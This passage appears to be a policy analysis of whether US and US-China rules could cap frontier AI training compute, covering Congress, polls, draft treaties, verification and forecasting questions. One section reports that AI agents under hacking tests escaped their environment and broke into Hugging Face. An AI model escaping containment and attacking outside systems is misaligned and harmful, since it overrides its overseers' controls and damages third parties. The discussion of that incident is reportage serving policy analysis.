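Others find the companies' proposals much too weak. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. Because models are becoming harder to understand as they grow more powerful, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, though these would not restrict training.

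Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a limit on compute would reduce demand for its chips. Its best-documented lobbying concerned exports. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, spent months persuading the administration to allow H200 sales to China. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped.

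The scandal has weakened the company in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited Huang as proof that technology executives cannot police themselves. But for now, lawmakers are using the scandal mainly to argue for tighter export controls, which would not limit American training runs.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. AI had been a prominent issue. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Casey Newton wrote in a column that groups that had spent heavily in favour of AI got almost nothing for their money, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

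The Democrats cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the rule that lets a minority block a vote, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in both houses. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* concludes that an AI bill will need support from both parties or a place in legislation that Congress has to pass, such as the defence bill. A cap could in theory pass that way too, but its sponsors would first need wide agreement on how high to set it. AP found in December that lawmakers had not even agreed on which basic ideas to include.

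Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle most AI safety legislation. The six-point framework she published on 7 October does not include a limit on training compute. It proposes federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

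Sanders is likely to chair the Senate committee on health, education and labour, which would give him hearings and a staff, but AI companies fall mainly under other committees. He complained in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that Congress is "way, way, way behind" in protecting people. Neither he nor Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, immediately supported a separate AI committee, and Wyden wanted to see the details first. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, thought it made no sense to take AI away from existing committees, but hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

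In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel to protect their own authority. House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This is a request, but starting in January the new majority will be able to subpoena companies.

The chairs agree more on audits and incident reports than on anything stricter. National Law Review mentions proposals for licensing and for federal charters like those banks hold. A charter could limit training if a company needed one before it trained a large model, but not if it needed one only to sell its products.

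Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer predicts that Congress will pass a frontier AI bill in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it. National Law Review is more doubtful, saying many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. The outcome could depend on a dispute over state laws. Republicans have wanted a federal law to replace state rules, partly so that companies face a single standard. Democrats mostly want it to set a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act moves towards her own party's position, which may explain why Obernolte has not signed on to it. Either version, if it passed, could let the government suspend a training run, but a cap on computing power has much less support.

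### What do voters want?

Polls show wide unease about AI. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an October survey cited by National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. In an exit poll after the midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

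The three similar percentages come from different questions. People who find development too fast may want the government to stop it, or may dislike the change but expect nothing from Congress. People who want more regulation may have in mind a law that only requires safety reports, or one that protects children from chatbots. The exit poll measured how much the subject mattered to voters, not which policy they preferred, so an enthusiast who wanted more data centres could have given the same answer as an opponent.

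The poll also asked about AI and data centres together. Many people object to data centres because of electricity bills, water or noise, and some of them may have no opinion about frontier models. If the pollsters had asked only about "limits on AI training", fewer voters might have called the issue a major factor.

None of these questions mentioned a downside. A poll on a compute cap could ask whether the government should limit the size of AI models to keep them under human control, or whether it should do so even if China then took the lead in AI. The first wording would probably get much more support. Answers to the second would be more useful for a forecast, because opponents of a cap would bring up China in every debate.

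Ballot measures are better evidence because they have consequences. Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions in November, according to Newsroom America, and Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 such measures. These measures limit computing power only indirectly and probably have little effect on training, since companies can build elsewhere. But they show that some voters will accept a restriction on computing capacity when data centres burden their own community. The benefit of a national cap would be less visible, because it would protect people from disasters that have not happened.

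### Did the summer's break-ins bring restrictions?

People who expect limits on AI often think a serious incident will force governments to act. Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this idea. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

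Two bills followed within days. The attack drew attention to both, but it did not prompt lawmakers to write them. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article reproduced by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, links the Kill Switch Act to OpenAI's disclosure. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. Obernolte and Trahan had developed the FRONTIER Act as part of a broader plan.

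The Kill Switch Act might not even have covered the attack, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Lawyers could argue that the test stopped being controlled as soon as the agents left it. Congress could easily fix the wording, but the gap is unsurprising because the bill was written with other accidents in mind.

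More proposals came in September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would have a federal agency write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents, but it would not restrict training or release. Thune's talks gained urgency in the same weeks. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as almost gone by 16 September, and the House had only that week left before its break.

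By early December Congress had enacted none of these bills, and nobody had limited training compute by law. The concrete federal responses were the voluntary accord, the request for incident reports and a new House caucus on AI safety. The caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to help assess future incidents.

That counts against a simple version of the claim, but the attack was a weak test of it. The attack killed nobody, so most voters had no direct experience of its effects. It also came just before an election, and four months is a short time for Congress to act. Purser is more optimistic about federal legislation than she was a year ago, because the public is paying attention and states are passing their own laws. If Congress enacts a frontier bill in 2027, the attack may have contributed.

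The government responded faster to the Nvidia scandal. The New York Times reported American officials' suspicions about Huang's acquaintance on 29 October, and 18 days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Officials could act quickly because they had an existing law to rely on and were restricting a foreign rival that both parties distrust. After the Hugging Face attack, Congress would have had to create new powers over American companies, against the president's wishes.

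A deadlier incident could change those wishes. National Law Review says comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major incident. Even then, the first response would probably target the model or company responsible, as the June order against Anthropic did. A compute cap makes most sense if people conclude that the whole next generation of models is too dangerous to build, and a single accident might not persuade them.

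## Could the United States and China agree on a limit?

An American cap on training compute would not apply to Chinese companies, and its opponents would often point this out. One answer is to put China under the same cap, and researchers have drafted treaties that would do this. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue talks about AI. The published terms on AI cover those talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but do not mention training compute.

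### Why one country's limit leads to an international one

A cap in one country slows the companies that obey it while foreign competitors catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

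A government that adopts a cap has a strong reason to persuade others to do the same. A treaty would also encourage domestic caps, because it restrains companies only once each country has written it into its own law. A domestic cap and an international one are therefore not independent events. If Washington adopted a cap, an agreement with Beijing would probably become more likely, and serious negotiations with Beijing would remove one of the main objections in Congress to a cap.

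### The competition argument

The usual argument against limiting American companies is that powerful AI will bring large military and economic advantages, and that China will get them first if American companies slow down, because it will keep building AI whatever the United States does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument on 20 November, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

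One reply is that a slowdown in the United States would also give Chinese companies less to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore expects China to take longer to catch up than the current American lead suggests. A pause would shrink that lead less than it seems, but Chinese companies could still move ahead after a year or so.

A more basic reply is that the race may not be worth winning. Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI, which believes that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape human control and threaten everyone, including the country that built it. Amodei thinks companies can build powerful AI safely, so he has more reason to worry about an authoritarian state building it first. Much of the argument about competition depends on how controllable AI will be.

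The disagreement also affects how much a verified agreement could achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a limit that both countries keep at 3, a race between them at 1, and limiting itself while the other races at 0. A government that mostly fears AI itself might value racing while the other side holds back at only 2. If p is the probability that the other side keeps the agreement, then

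value of complying = 3p

value of cheating = 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1.

Complying is better if p is above one half. Such a government needs only moderate confidence in its rival, and inspections could provide it.

A government that expects to win safely might value racing alone at 4. Cheating is then worth 3p + 1, which is always more than the 3p from complying, so confidence that the other side will comply is not enough. Inspections would also have to make cheating worse than complying. If getting caught leads back to a race worth 1, and the probability of getting caught is q, cheating on a partner who complies is worth 4(1 − q) + q. Complying is worth 3, so it is better if q is above one third. Verification can therefore remove the fear of losing for both kinds of government, but one that expects to win safely also has to expect that the other side will discover cheating and resume racing.

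### Four proposed treaties

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international agreements on AI and found four that set numerical thresholds. MIRI's is the strictest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines chip tracking, export controls and restrictions built into hardware. The other two, both from 2025, are Andrea Miotti and co-authors' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

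| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on hardware speed | Grok 4 (about 5e26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 1e24 FLOP; 1e23 for post-training | 1e22 FLOP | None, but monitoring above 16 H100s | Banned, 500 times over |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1e25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified | Banned, 50 times over |
| Miotti and co-authors | 1e27 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | 1e19 FLOP/s | Allowed with a licence |
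| Aguirre | 1e27 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | 1e20 FLOP/s | Allowed with a licence |

Koopmanschap worked on both papers. The later one lists 1e25 as a strict limit, but the original plan gives it only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, so the figure is less firm than it looks.

The two proposals with a cap of 1e27 FLOP differ mainly in their limits on hardware speed. Miotti's ceiling of 1e19 FLOP/s equals about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's equals about 100,000. If these ceilings apply to the hardware used for a single run, then at 40% utilisation a run the size of Grok 4 would take almost five months under Aguirre's limit and about four years under Miotti's. A run of 1e27 FLOP would take nearly eight years under Miotti's limit. In practice, his speed limit would therefore restrict large runs much more tightly than his compute cap.

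All four proposals count as limits under the narrow definition because each includes a ceiling on training, but they would affect the industry very differently. A cap of 1e27 FLOP would let companies continue roughly as they are but prevent the next increases in scale. MIRI's cap would forbid anyone to train another model like DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3e24 FLOP.

### MIRI's draft, step by step

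Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty with 15 articles. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and try to bring in every other country. A technical body would organise inspections and could adjust the thresholds, but either government could veto its decisions.

A developer planning a training run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would have to submit its code, training data and expected compute in advance, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so a Chinese official could block a medium-sized run at an American university, and an American official could do the same in China. The technical body could exempt activities such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety testing, even above the cap.

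The lower cap of 1e23 FLOP for post-training deals with models that already exist. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall those copies, but the cap would limit how much anyone could improve them.

Each country would then have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site, but they would still own them and could use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips. The 120-day deadline seems optimistic, since according to a table in the same document, authorities would register the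 smallest of these clusters only in the second year.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the threshold of 1e22 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 has a peak speed of about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, so 16 chips perform about 1.6e16 FLOP/s:

1e22 FLOP / 1.58e16 FLOP/s ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The same chips would need a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach the cap of 1e24. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they would take about 18 days to reach the level that requires approval and five years to reach the cap. Small clusters outside the monitoring system could therefore reach the approval level, but few people would run them long enough to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals.

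Inspectors would use site visits, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the declared chips were doing. If they could not tell whether the chips were training a prohibited model, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research, because algorithmic progress would otherwise quickly undo the limit on chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years. Parties would restrict work on more efficient training of general AI, on training methods that work outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

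To check compliance with the research ban, officials would interview researchers and track where they work. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The authors admit that a small group working on an entirely different approach to AI, using ordinary computers, might go unnoticed. Governments would probably find the research ban the hardest part of the agreement to enforce.

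If a country broke the rules, the others would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military strikes to disable its AI hardware, and other parties would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large AI clusters or make them unusable.

These rules look stronger against other countries than against the two leading members. The United States or China could request an inspection of a suspicious site in the other's territory, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus, so the suspected country could block it. Blocking an inspection would itself be a warning, and both governments would continue to use their own intelligence services. But each would ultimately have to rely on its ability to detect the other's cheating and its willingness to threaten a nuclear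 power.

### Could each side check the other?

Verification methods differ for new chips, existing chips and the work that chips do. The table summarises how ready the methods are, based on assessments by Scher and colleagues and by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Layer | What inspectors would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Track each new chip from the factory to a declared site | Feasible now |
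| Location of existing chips | Compare declarations with sales records, satellite images and intelligence | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Data-centre inspection | Place people and cameras at declared sites | Feasible now, but intrusive |
| Workload checks | Establish whether chips are training models or running them | Partly ready; secure tools in chips may take two to five years |

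Tracking new chips is the easiest part because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI processors, and three companies make the special memory they need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at these factories. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Taiwan would also need a special arrangement, since Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without having signed the nuclear treaty.

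Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of them to specific companies, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

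Satellites can identify most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, because such sites need a lot of electricity and cooling. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a government tried to hide it. These figures are uncertain, and the 10,000 threshold for identifying most sites comes from a single study using public images. Intelligence agencies can probably do better.

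A high cap is much easier to verify than a low one, because a hidden site would take longer to exceed it. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP in three days and 1e25 in a month, but would need eight years to reach 1e27. If governments had to lower the cap as algorithms improved, verification would become harder, since each reduction would let smaller and less visible sites break the rules.

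Inspecting declared sites does not require new technology, but inspectors from a rival country might learn commercial or military secrets. MIRI's draft would allow less physical access to sensitive sites and more automated monitoring, but the tools for this are not yet fully reliable.

Workload checks have to distinguish prohibited training from permitted inference. Inspectors could rerun part of a company's declared job and compare the results, or require slower connections between chips, which hamper training much more than inference. Engineers could also build controls into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips that stop working without a renewed licence or after a fixed number of operations. They acknowledge that not all such hardware changes are ready for use.

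Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand covert tampering by a government. Weaker versions might take only months. They think governments could add controls to existing chips in one to two years once the technology was ready and they knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the chips would have to stay switched off.

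Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring declared sites is a solvable problem because a complete shutdown always remains possible. This is technically true, but a government might not accept an agreement that could require it to shut down its commercial data centres because a rival had doubts. They deliberately leave out such legal, commercial and political obstacles, and do not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. Their work therefore gives good grounds for thinking a high cap is technically verifiable, but much less reason to expect either country to accept the inspections.

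### When would a limit end?

MIRI's proposed agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and theft, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the technology. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

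Some people hope to shorten the wait by using AI systems to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones might already be dangerous. They also argue that a country can shorten a long pause if alignment turns out to be easy, but may not be able to extend a short one in time.

None of these conditions comes with a test for whether it has been met. Governments might disagree for years about whether experts had reached a consensus, especially if one government expected to benefit more than the others from resuming. The Council would review the agreement every three years but could change it only if all its members agreed. So either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place, and the other could escape them only by leaving the agreement and giving up its chips.

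Vague exit conditions probably make a government less willing to sign. A fixed end date would be clearer but would encourage both sides to stockpile chips for use after the limit expired. MIRI's draft lets the Council restrict chip production, partly to prevent such stockpiling.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

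The summit, which ended on 25 September, produced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents did not reach a formal AI agreement.

The U.S. and Chinese governments' accounts of their AI talks are very similar. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November. The Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the next exchange in November. Neither account mentions training compute, inspections or a slowdown.

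Bessent said in early November that the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the governments were still setting up the incident channel. Public reports do not show clearly whether they held the promised exchange before the end of the month.

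On 19 November Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting included this understanding. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

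A rule about military decisions would not limit training, because an army could train a model of any size and still require an officer to approve its recommendations. The other agreements would not count as limits under any of the three definitions either.

### Is a mutual limit realistic?

The incident channel could still be a first step. MIRI does not expect governments to accept its treaty immediately and describes six possible stages. The early ones include joint declarations, secure communication channels and confidential reports about powerful models. The countries would then notify each other of large training runs, and would negotiate a ban only in the third stage. The September agreement covers a small part of these steps, and neither government has shown any sign of planning to take the rest.

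In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that even this channel would first require both governments to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Congress has not yet passed a reporting requirement, although some American states have. If the two governments struggled to exchange incident reports, they would be unlikely to exchange lists of data centres.

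Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The other experts VOA interviewed also expected the governments to focus on incidents rather than negotiate comprehensive rules.

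Trump's position is a more immediate obstacle. At the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that people had to be careful with it. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents can make less formal agreements without that vote, but a successor could abandon them more easily.

China's position is harder to judge. Xi speaks of human control more readily than Trump does, but this does not commit him to a cap or to foreign inspectors. A cap could suit China, which has fewer advanced chips, because a shortage matters less if nobody may train very large models. For the same reason, some Americans would see a cap as giving away their main advantage. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

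Chip policy sharpens the conflict. MIRI's draft would normally allow monitored sales of AI chips between members to give countries a reason to join. The United States would have to relax its chip controls on China just as both parties in Congress want to tighten them. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides might prefer to make progress on farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

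The leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A pledge there to notify each other of large training runs would be a much stronger sign that they are moving towards a limit than another statement about human control, because both governments would have to start measuring training compute and sharing the results.

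## How is a forecasting question about compute limits written?

A forecast that "governments will limit AI training" can be scored only if the question specifies which governments count, what kind of limit qualifies, and what evidence would prove it. For example, if Trump and Xi promised to notify each other of large training runs, two slightly different questions about a US-China agreement might resolve in opposite ways.

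Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative have published questions on the subject. On Manifold, users bet play money and the market price serves as the probability. RAND, a research organisation, combined forecasts from analysts, specialists and the public until it ended its programme.

Three of these questions have detailed criteria. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* had a deadline of 1 January 2025. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* runs to the end of 2033. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work.) RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls aimed at frontier AI development and ran to 31 July 2026. The table lists their writers'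 choices.

| Choice | Training runs (Manifold) | Moratorium (Manifold) | Export controls (RAND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | US government | US, China, EU and UK, or a smaller coalition that threatens outsiders | US government |
| Act | Commits to a restriction | Adopts a moratorium or strict limits | Implements new or expanded controls |
| Object limited | Training runs above a stated size | Frontier AI | Frontier model weights, or computing for frontier training |
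| Legal force | Executive order, law or binding regulation | Binding or enforced | Legally enforceable |
| Scope | Runs under US jurisdiction; military exemptions allowed | General-purpose frontier AI | More than one country or entity |
| Date | Before 1 January 2025 | Before 1 January 2034 | In effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026 |
| Proof | News reports, official statements or legal documents | Mainly binding laws and statements by heads of state | Commerce Department, Federal Register, export regulations or executive orders |
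| Unclear cases | No, unless a source confirms a commitment | No, if the intent to enforce is unclear | No general rule |

### Who acts, and what do they limit?

The Metaculus question *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* opened in May 2023 and resolved as No when its deadline passed at the end of 2025. An older Metaculus question, *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050* (2022), is still open.

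Both questions are about computing capacity, and the closed one specified the capacity that "individuals or companies are allowed to have". Congress could forbid training runs above 1e27 FLOP without limiting how many chips anyone owns. On a natural reading, then, a limit on capacity would resolve either question as Yes, but a cap on training compute would not.

A capacity limit might count even if it had nothing to do with AI. Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* reproduces the 2026 question's background, which mentions cryptography, cryptocurrency and the environment as other possible reasons for a limit. The 2050 question, by the user haukurth, also has tags for cryptography and cryptocurrency. If Congress limited computing hardware to stop cryptocurrency miners from straining the electricity grid, forecasters who had thought only about AI could be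 right or wrong for a reason they hadn't considered.

Under Manifold's moratorium question, a compute limit counts only if governments clearly intend it to prevent AGI-level systems, so a cap they justified by electricity use would not count.

The question also has strict requirements for who adopts the moratorium. It can resolve Yes if the United States, China, the EU and the UK all do. A treaty between only the United States and China would fail that test, even with a low cap and full inspections. The question can also resolve Yes if a smaller coalition adopts the moratorium and commits to enforcing it against outsiders through diplomatic pressure and credible threats of escalation. MIRI's draft treaty might qualify this way with just two members, but only because it provides for sanctions and even military strikes.

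### What legal force does the rule need?

The Manifold question on large training runs was created shortly after an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Its criteria required a specific threshold for a large run but allowed several kinds of restriction, including a permit system and penalties for developers who trained above the threshold "without meeting certain safety or governance requirements".

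That second kind is a duty rather than a limit. Executive Order 14110 later imposed a reporting duty above 1e26 operations, but the question still settled as No in January 2025. That result makes sense if the criteria required a moratorium, a word that appears in them repeatedly, because a duty to report to the government is not a moratorium. But the writer had mixed duties, licences and bans in one question, so a bettor who relied on the clause about penalties could reasonably have argued for Yes, on the grounds that reporting is a governance requirement.

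Platforms also differ on which legal instruments count. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* accepted only an act of Congress and expressly excluded executive orders. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026* accepts a law or a final binding rule from a federal agency. Another Manifold question, on emergency shutdown systems for large computing clusters, requires only that the United States "creates a policy". An executive order requiring developers to get permits for large runs could resolve the question on training runs as Yes, but not the RAND question on legislation. It would probably not count under the Mythos+ wording until an agency had issued a final rule.

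RAND's export-control question counts a rule as implemented if its effective date falls before the deadline, even if enforcement starts later. The question could therefore resolve Yes because of a rule like the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

Informal pressure causes the opposite problem. *AISN #76*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a US government decision to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while OpenAI presented the delay as its response to a request. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* counts a restriction only if a company is "legally required" to impose it, so a request would not count even if it was hard to refuse.

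### How large is a large run?

A threshold in FLOP is at least the same number for everyone. Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* instead uses a dollar amount, giving as an example of a frontier model one trained with as much compute "as $1 billion can buy today". At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $1 billion buys about 7e26 FLOP, somewhat more than Grok 4 used. At $4 it buys half as much, and Grok 4 would exceed the threshold. "Today" presumably means the day the question opened, so whoever settles it in 2028 will need rental prices from that day.

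The Manifold question on training runs used a model with more than 100 billion parameters as its example. Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, as Trinity Large shows.

### Does an order to one company "apply broadly"?

The hardest condition to meet in RAND's export-control question is that controls must "apply broadly and not be limited to a single country or entity". This excludes much American policy, because a chip control that applies only to China does not count. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, an earlier question about 2025, had almost the same condition.

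The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came seven weeks before the deadline. Whether the order applied broadly depends on who the "entity" is. In American export law the word often refers to the foreign recipient, as in the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations that exporters face restrictions on supplying. On that reading, the order was extremely broad because it covered every foreigner in the world. RAND's example of a control that qualifies, a global one with exceptions for some countries, fits this reading because it is about recipients. But if the entity is the company that has to obey, an order to one developer about two named models is plainly too narrow.

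The order may also fail two of RAND's other requirements. RAND required the text of a regulation to identify AI models or training as something it controls, and a letter to a company is not a regulation in the usual sense. The control also had to cover the transfer of frontier model weights or the computing used for frontier training. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet without receiving the weights, and the order did not stop any training. The case for No therefore looks stronger, even if the order applied broadly.

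It is unknown how RAND would have read the clause, since there seems to be no published resolution of this question. RAND has closed the platform and keeps a read-only archive. RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that RAND scored 298 of the 409 questions it published.

A question by Manifold users, *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, covers the same kind of event with almost the opposite scope. It resolves Yes if the government newly restricts one other model from one American company before the end of 2026. A partial restriction is enough, such as a ban on serving the model in China. An order counts as soon as the government issues it, even if it is later withdrawn. A repeat of the June order against a different company would be a clear Yes on Manifold and probably a No under RAND's wording. Controls on chips or compute do not count on Manifold, so the question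 does not cover training limits.

Two chip rules show how RAND's other conditions work. The January 2026 change on chip sales to China fell within RAND's period, but it concerned chips in general and mostly loosened the rules. The November rule on rented chips covers several countries and comes closer to meeting the conditions, but it is not specific to frontier training and came three and a half months too late.

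### Two versions of a US-China treaty

Metaculus has run two groups of questions, each with several deadlines, about a treaty between the United States and China that "controls or monitors" AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires the two countries to have signed the treaty, while *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires them to be party to it.

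| Deadline | Signed (January 2025) | Party to (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 19% |
| 2035 | 59% | 30% |
| 2040 | 71% | 40% |

A country usually becomes party to a treaty only after ratifying it, which can take a very long time. In 1996, the United States and China both signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions, and neither has ratified it. If forecasters had the distinction between signing a treaty and becoming party to it in mind, their figures for 2040 imply that a signed treaty has a 56% chance of binding both countries by then (40 divided by 71). The implied chances for 2030 and 2035 are similar, at 54% and 51%.

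That consistency may be a coincidence. Only 19 people had forecast the "signed" version, and Trump returned to office in the six months between the two sets of figures. Some forecasters may not have noticed the legal distinction. Someone quoting "the Metaculus forecast" for a US-China treaty could cite either 71% or 40%, and neither number is precise enough to support much of an argument.

The phrase "controls or monitors" is also broad. A treaty that required both governments to report AI incidents might count as monitoring, even if it placed no limit on training. So even the lower figure probably overstates the chance of a joint compute cap.

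### When the rule behind a question disappears

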